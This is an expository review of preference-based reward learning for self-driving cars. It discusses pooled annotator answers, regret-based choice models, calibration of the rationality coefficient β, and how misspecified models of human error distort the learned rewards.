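Noise in people's answers can make the pooled result fairer. Suppose 60% of passengers slightly prefer the faster trajectory, by 0.5, and 40% find it frightening and prefer the slower one by 4. At β = 1, the first group picks the faster trajectory 62% of the time and the second only 2% of the time. The faster trajectory gets 38% of all answers, so the pooled reward favours the slower one. If nobody made mistakes, the faster one would win by 60 to 40. Noisy answers carry some information about how strongly people feel, but only if people err less when more is at stake.

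Asking people to compare only two options at a time can also hide how they disagree. In one family, one person might rank three driving styles A, B, C and another might rank them C, B, A. In a second family, the rankings might be B, A, C and C, A, B. If everyone answers equally often and without mistakes, both families split 50–50 on every pair. But the first family always ranks B in the middle and the second always ranks A there, so a single question asking for a full ranking distinguishes them. Bıyık uses such ranking questions to learn several reward functions at once.

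Recent work on pooled answers mostly concerns simulated robots that walk or handle objects. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on labels from crowds of annotators, who disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The model contains four small networks, called experts, and another network that sets their weights for each trajectory. The weighted average of the experts' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The method had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, though it wasn't the best on every task.

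Yuan and colleagues intend the experts to capture different people's criteria, but the experts' weights depend only on the trajectory, and the model has no information about who gave each answer. Each trajectory therefore still gets one reward. If two annotators give opposite answers about the same pair, the model can only fit a compromise, as a single network would. The improvement may come from a more flexible reward function, which is useful but doesn't represent disagreement between annotators.

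Other methods distinguish between people. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed learning a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single one. In the same year, Poddar and colleagues placed all users in a shared space of preferences, so that a few answers are enough to locate a new user. This seems well suited to a fleet of cars, because a new passenger wouldn't have to answer a hundred questions. More recent methods sort users into groups with similar preferences or build each user's reward from a common set of components.

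Kim and Choi train a separate reward model for each user, but point out that this may not be enough. Some reward functions are hard for a robot to learn to satisfy, so the robot can behave poorly for a user with unusual tastes even if its model of those tastes is exact. Their program first trains the robot for users whose preferences are easier to satisfy, then uses the resulting behaviour as a starting point for users whose preferences are harder. They tested it with up to 100 simulated users, who wanted, for example, simulated robots to run at various speeds. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method. The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences, so it is unclear how much real people would gain.

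None of this is necessary when a robot learns from one passenger at a time. Pooling answers is also less harmful when people mostly agree, as they did in several of the driving studies. But to check whether people agree, a designer needs a record of who gave each answer, and keeping one takes no extra effort.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

In one animation, a car races towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car is about to hit the wall but swerves and only scrapes it. If a crash and a scrape both have negative rewards and nothing else matters, the first clip has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet. Yet most people would probably say the second car drove better.

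This example comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge a trajectory by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that anyone could still obtain from a given state. With made-up numbers, the two clips compare as follows:

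| | Racing towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward still possible at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best reward still possible at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The choice model is the same logistic formula with regret in place of reward, so it predicts that people usually choose the clip with the lower regret. When outcomes are uncertain, regret also leaves out luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. A passenger who judges by regret would object to overtaking on a blind bend even if no car was coming.

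Knox and colleagues tested both models with people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. They first taught participants how much money the van gained or lost for reaching its destination, hitting a sheep or driving over rough ground. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

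The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. This means the total-reward model assigned the actual answers a typical probability of 54%, and the regret model assigned them 57%. The improvement is modest, and neither model predicted the answers very well. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable because participants could answer "same" and neither model allows for ties.

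In a more direct check, using pairs with the same difference in total reward, participants still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end (correlation 0.3 or higher, p < .0001). The total-reward model can't explain this preference.

The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often. The comparison gave the total-reward model an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to help it. Without those pairs, the total-reward model led to worse behaviour than choosing actions at random.

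One reason for such failures is that a constant reward per time step cancels out in a comparison of clips of equal length, so it can't be learned from the answers. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. If a van loses a dollar per second until it reaches its destination, its best plan is to get there quickly, but if it gains a dollar per second, its best plan is never to arrive. Regret changes when the best behaviour changes, so the regret model avoids this problem. The driving studies in the top-down simulator mostly avoid it too, because the car plans over a fixed number of time steps.

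Driving questions also avoid part of the larger problem. Both trajectories in Sadigh's questions begin in the same state, so V(start) cancels. If both also ended the trip, there would be no future left to consider, and the two models would be identical if outcomes were certain. But driving clips usually stop before the trip ends. In the slow-car question, the overtaking car ends up with an open road ahead, while the other is still stuck.

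For the cautious passenger, following scored 0.30 higher than overtaking. Suppose this passenger thinks ahead and values the open road 0.40 more than being stuck. They now prefer overtaking by 0.10 and choose it 73% of the time at β = 10, instead of 5%. The robot, which counts only the reward in the clips, would take a choice to overtake as strong evidence that the passenger is hurried.

A feature can sometimes account for what might happen after the clip ends. People dislike being close to another car mainly because of what may happen next, so a total-reward model with closeness as a feature already captures part of what the regret model would add. A feature for open road at the end of the clip would do the same in the slow-car question.

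The regret model also has drawbacks. To compute V, the robot must work out the best possible driving for every set of weights it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate this by picking the best behaviour from a ready-made library for each set of weights. The belief can also have several peaks, because V is not linear in the weights. And the model assumes that people can recognise the best decision. The researchers deliberately made this difficult in the delivery task, but they had also taught participants the exact rewards, which nobody can do for a passenger's private preferences.

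*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the robot treats their answers as judgements of reward. In that case, the robot actually learns a score for each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. If it learned these scores perfectly, the mistake would be harmless, since the trajectory with the highest total would still consist of the best actions. But if a small error puts the best actions slightly above zero, a car that can choose when to end its trip can keep raising its total by never ending it. The weighted sum in the basic method is unlikely to match the scores exactly, because a handful of features can't describe everything that affects the rest of a drive.

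Designers can reduce the problem without changing the choice model. If both animations run until the two cars are in similar situations, for example until the slow car has turned off, V(end) nearly cancels too. The clips would take longer to watch, so the passenger could answer fewer questions.

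## Can the robot learn how a person errs instead of assuming it?

In the choice model, the number β sets how often people make mistakes, and the exponential formula sets which mistakes they make. A robot can estimate β by asking questions whose right answers it already knows. But it can't determine the form of the mistakes from any number of answers without further assumptions.

### Lending the person a reward function

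Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measure β in a separate calibration phase. They give the person a reward function, such as a number of points for each colour of tile a robot crosses, and ask for answers that fit those points instead of the person's own taste. The robot knows the points, so it can recognise every mistake. It then picks the β that makes the person's actual answers most probable:

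fitted β = the β that maximises Σ log P(answer | known rewards, β)

If every calibration question has a reward difference of 1 and the person gets 16 out of 20 right, the fitted β is log(16/4), or 1.39. If the differences vary, setting the derivative to zero gives this condition:

total reward of the chosen options = total reward the model expects from the person

The maximum-entropy derivation used the same condition to determine β, but nobody had measured the average reward it required. Calibration measures it.

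The estimate of β is fairly rough. The most useful calibration questions are ones the person gets right about 92% of the time, because easier ones produce too few mistakes and answers to harder ones are too close to guesses. Even with ideal questions, the standard error after n comparisons is about 1.5 × β/√n, which is a third of β after 20 comparisons and 15% of β after 100.

Without calibration, the robot can't separate β from the length of the weights, because the formula contains only their product, β × w · ψ. Calibration fixes the weights, so only β remains unknown.

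But the calibration gives reliability *per point*, and the scale of a passenger's own preferences is still unknown. Suppose the calibration gives β = 4 for borrowed weights of length 1. If the passenger's own preferences are mild, with weights of length 0.25, they will answer questions about their own taste as erratically as someone with β = 1 and weights of length 1. A robot that fixes the length at 1 will then overestimate their reliability fourfold. It can instead let the length vary and estimate it from the answers.

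### What a wrong β costs

Ghosal and colleagues tested three robots on a simulated grid with tiles in four colours. Simulated users demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or watched the robot's planned route and chose when to stop it. The users first gave 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known reward functions, and then five answers about an unknown one. One robot used the β fitted to the calibration answers, another always assumed β = 1, and a third knew the true value.

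When users were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the default β and about the same behaviour as the true β. When users were more reliable than the default β implies, using the default reduced reward very little, although the learned weights were less accurate. This agrees with the earlier advice that designers who have to guess β should guess low.

This happens because the probability the robot gives to a mistaken answer under the true weights is at most exp(−β × reward lost), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the cautious passenger in the slow-car question taps "overtake" by mistake, raising the assumed β from 10 to 30 cuts the probability of that answer from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 8,000.

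Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe when the person chooses perfectly. They argue that the true reward would then be among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. The proof fails because it compares options under one reward function when it should compare reward functions. In the earlier question about speed and the gap, for example, a perfect chooser who cares about both equally picks the larger gap. At β = 1, that answer is more likely under weights that favor the gap than under the true weights. The simulations still support guessing low, but a low β can distort the learned weights even if the person never errs.

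Fitting β also helped with users who didn't follow the exponential formula. Some simulated users were short-sighted and undervalued later rewards, and others judged a route mainly by its best moment. With both biases at once, the robots learning from demonstrations had these average losses, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random:

| | Average loss |
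|---|---|
| Default β | 0.37 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 |
| Exact model of the biases | 0.05 |

Fitting β alone recovered most of what an exact model of the biases would have gained. It didn't help with optimistic users, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their fitted β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value from calibration didn't work for the unknown reward. With very strong optimism, every reward function explained their behaviour about equally badly.

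Optimism should matter less for comparison questions, because the passenger has no outcomes to predict. Short-sightedness can still affect the answers, for instance if a passenger pays more attention to the first seconds of a clip than to the last. In simulations of short-sighted answers to comparison questions, fitting β helped substantially, but only when the bias was mild enough for the reward to be recoverable at all. Fitting β had similar benefits in a small three-lane driving simulator, where the features were crashing and the choice of lane.

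The earlier paper *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compared robots that knew the type of irrationality with robots that always assumed the exponential formula, on random decision problems and in a simulated car. Assuming the wrong model harmed learning far more than any of the irrationalities did when the robot knew about them. But the robots that assumed the formula used β = 10. With short-sighted users, the disadvantage of Ghosal and colleagues' default β grew when they raised it from 1 to 5 and shrank when they lowered it to 0.5. Some of the damage in the earlier study may therefore come from too much confidence in the answers.

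Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. For each function, the robot fitted β on the other four and then tried to learn the fifth. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the robot moved six times per second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. Fitting β helped with demonstrations (p = .02) and when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = .0001), but not significantly with comparisons (p = .34). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

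The result for comparisons matters most for a car that asks comparison questions, and it is the least encouraging. But it may not apply well to driving. Participants could see the points for each colour and how long each route spent on it, so they could calculate the right answer, whereas a passenger comparing two overtakes has no points to add up. This difference is also a weakness of calibration with borrowed rewards, because people may be much more reliable at counting points than at judging their own comfort.

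### When should the robot ask for a demonstration?

The assumed β also determines which kind of feedback looks worth requesting. A demonstration lets a person choose from far more trajectories than a comparison does, so a noisy person will often pick one that reveals nothing. A comparison leaves out those uninformative trajectories.

Suppose there are 100 possible manoeuvres and four equally likely passengers. Each passenger loves one manoeuvre (reward 1), hates one (reward −1) and is indifferent to the rest. The passengers form two pairs, and within each pair, one loves what the other hates. The information gain is then:

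| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.02 bits | 1.99 bits |
| Best comparison question | 0.24 bits | 1.00 bit |

A demonstration almost certainly identifies the passenger at β = 10, but at β = 1 the passenger has a 95% chance of picking one of the 96 manoeuvres that nobody cares about. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their grid, even when people were equally reliable at both kinds of feedback.

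The right β can matter more for choosing the request or for interpreting the reply, depending on how the assumed β is wrong. In one simulation, users were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). The right β mattered mainly for choosing, because it led the robot to ask for comparisons, and interpreting those with too low a β did little harm. In another, the robot assumed β = 10 for everything, but users had a β of 1 for demonstrations and less for the rest. The robot still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations but treated them as far more reliable than they were, so the right β would have helped mainly with interpreting them.

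This weakens the earlier case for always collecting demonstrations first. Bıyık and colleagues' theorem supports that order if the robot will collect demonstrations anyway. If the passenger has little time and drives badly in the simulator, the robot may learn more by skipping demonstrations and only asking questions.

### A wrong β with unlimited answers

A wrong β can be harmless if the robot has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a robot with a wrong model of human behaviour can still learn a reward that ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. They prove that, if the robot would learn the right ranking from a person who fit the assumed model, an error is harmless exactly when the real person behaves as the model predicts for some other reward with the same ranking.

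Multiplying all rewards by a positive number keeps the ranking and affects behaviour in the same way as changing β, so a wrong β is harmless by this standard. Skalse and Abate's results concern observed behaviour, but this part also applies to answers, because scaling the rewards in the logistic formula has the same effect as changing β.

Ghosal and colleagues found large costs because their robots had only five answers to learn from, and because they fixed the length of the weights at 1. The second restriction hurts even with unlimited answers. Suppose a passenger has β = 3.16 and cares three times as much about speed as about the gap. Half the questions differ by one unit of speed and half by one unit of gap. The weights that best fit an endless series of answers are:

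| The robot's assumption | Learned importance of speed relative to the gap |
|---|---|
| β = 3.16, length exactly 1 | 3.0 to 1 (correct) |
| β = 1, length at most 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| β = 10, length exactly 1 | 9.7 to 1 |
| β = 10, length at most 1 | 3.0 to 1 (correct) |

With β = 1, the passenger's choices about speed are more consistent than the model predicts, so the robot underestimates how much more speed matters than the gap. With β = 10 and a weight vector of fixed length, the passenger makes more mistakes about speed than the model predicts, and the robot compensates by treating the gap as nearly irrelevant. If the length can vary, the robot corrects for the high β by shrinking the weights.

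So a low β is safer when the robot has only a few answers, but after very many answers a high β with room to shrink is better. A designer can get most of the benefit of both by allowing long weight vectors and starting with a prior that favours short ones. The robot then draws only weak conclusions from the first answers and becomes more confident only if the passenger answers consistently.

Skalse and Abate also show that the ranking stays the same under potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching each state and subtracts it on leaving. The regret model likewise adds the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the first, so mistaking regret for reward would be harmless if the robot learned perfectly.

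### A better model that learned worse

Basu tested two kinds of error in the model of the follow-up question, which asks passengers which feature decided their choice. In the first test, the robot assumed a rationality coefficient of 2.5 for naming the feature, but the simulated users were noisier or steadier than it assumed. The robot learned better when users were steadier and worse when they were noisier. It still learned better than it did from comparisons alone, but not as well as it did from users who never erred.

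Badly named features probably did so little damage because, with a low coefficient, the robot doesn't rely much on the names. If the hurried passenger in the slow-car question names one of the four features at random, some names favour the hurried passenger and others the cautious one, and on average a name moves the odds only about 9% in the wrong direction. The comparison itself, at the simulation's β of 5, moves the logarithm of the odds about ten times as far in the right direction.

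In the second test, letting users answer "I don't know" helped, but the robot learned much worse when it also predicted those answers while choosing its questions.

As the researchers suspected, volume removal probably explains a lot of this. If the user skips the follow-up, only two answers are possible, and the robot can remove at most half the volume on average. With seven features and no skipping, there are 14 possible combined answers, and the robot can remove up to 13/14 on average. A robot that predicts skipping will therefore avoid any question whose follow-up users might skip, even if the comparison alone would be very informative. It is left with questions in which one feature clearly dominates, and those may reveal little about how the user trades off features.

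The robot also ignored the evidence in skips. According to its better model, users skip only if all the features contribute about equally, so a skip is evidence about the weights. But when a user skipped, the robot updated its belief using only the comparison.

If the questions are fixed and the prior is right, a robot that interprets answers with the correct model of how people choose gives their true weights at least as high a log probability, on average over people, as it would with any other model. A more accurate model can still lead to worse learning if the robot also uses it to choose questions by a poor rule, or if the person is unlike most people in the prior.

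A third reason is that a more faithful model often has more numbers to estimate. Suppose a passenger errs on one question in five, and the robot fits β from five calibration questions. The passenger has a 33% chance of getting all five right, which makes the fitted β infinite. The robot will then assume the passenger never errs, and will rule out the true weights at the passenger's first error. A robot that had assumed β = 1 would have recovered. With 20 calibration questions, the chance falls to about 1%, and a prior over β prevents the problem altogether.

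The same caution applies to prospect theory and other models with several parameters if the robot has to learn all the parameters from one passenger's twenty answers.

### What the passenger wants, and how they fail to get it

So far the robot has assumed the exponential formula and learned one number in it. It could instead try to learn the whole relation between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can never reveal this relation.

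They describe a person by two things, a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour. For a driver who always overtakes slow cars, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The driver wants to overtake and is good at getting what they want.
- The driver wants to stay behind and always does the opposite of what they want.
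- The driver wants nothing in particular and overtakes out of habit.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More data doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a robot that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't tell which pair of planner and reward function is the right one. They add that without assumptions about the planner, no policy is safe, because for any policy, some possible reward function makes the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

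Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
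2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that description. One says that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another says that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and 0 for anything else.
3. The true explanation also has to describe the person's biases in detail, so it is probably longer.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd explanations. It also can't rule out that the person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

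Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support with examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for things. A full account of a person has to specify the strength of this effect separately for chocolate and for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices count as irrational. These arguments are decent, but the reversed explanation is enough to cause trouble even if the conjecture is wrong.

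The result concerns observed behaviour, but the same basic ambiguity affects answers. In the logistic formula, changing the signs of both β and the weights leaves β × w · ψ unchanged. A passenger who dislikes collisions and tends to pick the trajectory they like more therefore gives the same answers as one who enjoys collisions and tends to pick the trajectory they like less. The robot concludes that the passenger dislikes collisions only because its designer assumed that β is positive.

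Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning they are judgements about what counts as a want and what counts as an error, which no observation can supply. This assumption is easy to defend for comparison questions because the passenger is trying to tell the robot which trajectory they prefer, whereas a driver who stays in lane isn't trying to communicate a preference. Calibration supports the assumption further by showing that the person can pick the better option when the robot knows which it is, but we must still assume that the person treats questions about their own taste in the same way.

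Subtler errors are harder to rule out. Suppose the cautious passenger, whose weight on closeness is −0.7, sees only half of the closeness in an animation because the cars look small from above. They will answer exactly like someone who sees all of it and has a weight of −0.35. Suppose the car then considers a manoeuvre that gains 0.10 on the other features and adds 0.2 to closeness. The manoeuvre is worth 0.03 under the learned weights, so the car goes ahead, but it is worth −0.04 under the passenger's real weights. Showing more animations would not reveal the mistake, but asking the passenger to estimate some gaps in metres might, as might a ride in a real car.

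One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. In an appendix, they suggest looking at how a person makes a decision as well as at the decision itself. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to an opponent she hopes to seduce. She probably wants the money if her decision depends on her cards' odds of winning, but she may want to lose if it depends on how confident her opponent looks. The follow-up question about the decisive feature is a small step in this direction, although the robot also has to interpret the passenger's stated reason.

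Another reply is that robots need far less freedom than the argument gives them. The basic method considers only weighted sums of a few features and one formula for mistakes, which excludes the absurd explanations. This is a good reason to keep simple choice models rather than replace them with a neural network that learns the planner from scratch. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations in several similar tasks. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

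### How wrong can the model be?

If the robot can't learn the true model of a person's mistakes, it needs one that is close enough. Hong and colleagues studied how errors in the model affect the reward learned from demonstrations. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it.

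Their first result is that for any assumed model, any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any limit on the divergence, however small, the robot learns badly wrong weights for some possible person within that limit, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. With continuous actions, a steering angle of precisely 3.1415 degrees has practically no probability. Making it a billion times more likely for some rewards barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but completely changes what the robot infers from seeing it. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, which seems right. The construction also doesn't work for comparison questions, because they have only two possible answers and the change can't be confined to a tiny fraction of them.

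The second result is more encouraging. If the logarithm of the choice probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the weights change, then on average

squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Comparison answers don't strictly satisfy this condition when there are several weights, because a question about two equally fast trajectories gives no information about the speed weight. But with very many answers, only the average over all the questions needs to be curved. The learned weights fit the answers at least as well as the true weights, which fall short of a perfect fit by exactly the divergence. The curvature then limits how far the learned weights can be from the true ones.

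Suppose there is a single weight with a true value of 1, β = 1, and the two options in each question differ by one unit. The passenger answers 10% of the questions at random and follows the formula on the rest. The divergence is only 0.0013, and the bound limits the error in the weight to 0.117. The robot learns a weight of 0.885, an error of 0.115, so the bound is nearly exact here.

The guarantee is much weaker if the robot expects almost no mistakes. Suppose β = 5, the reward difference is 2, and the passenger answers wrongly once in 100 questions instead of the predicted once in 22,000. The divergence is still only 0.044, but the logistic curve is almost flat there, so c is tiny, and the robot learns a weight of 0.46 instead of 1. A small error in the model can therefore make the learned weight very inaccurate if it concerns answers to which the model assigns almost no probability. This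 is another reason not to set β too high.

Hong and colleagues tested their bound with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, with no sudden failures.

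This is reassuring, but the test was quite easy because the robot had only one number to learn and its models improved in a straight line towards the correct model. A real designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another might not see such steady progress. The condition on curvature can also fail, for example if a passenger's preferences depend on their mood. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound then could lead to catastrophic errors.

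In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the standard models of behaviour, including noisy rationality, and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion, which depends on their curvature condition. Both studies concern behaviour that a robot observes. Comparison questions avoid some of the difficulties, because the person doesn't have to plan and the robot chooses the options.

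Comparison questions also mostly avoid errors about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study these errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Someone who buys the package with the flashy design may have had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, but a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that they value flashy packaging. Some of these errors do little harm, but at the extreme the robot believes the person made the worst possible choice and learns the opposite of what they want. With a comparison question, the robot can make such an error only if the passenger didn't watch one of the animations, which it can prevent by playing both to the end before it accepts an answer.
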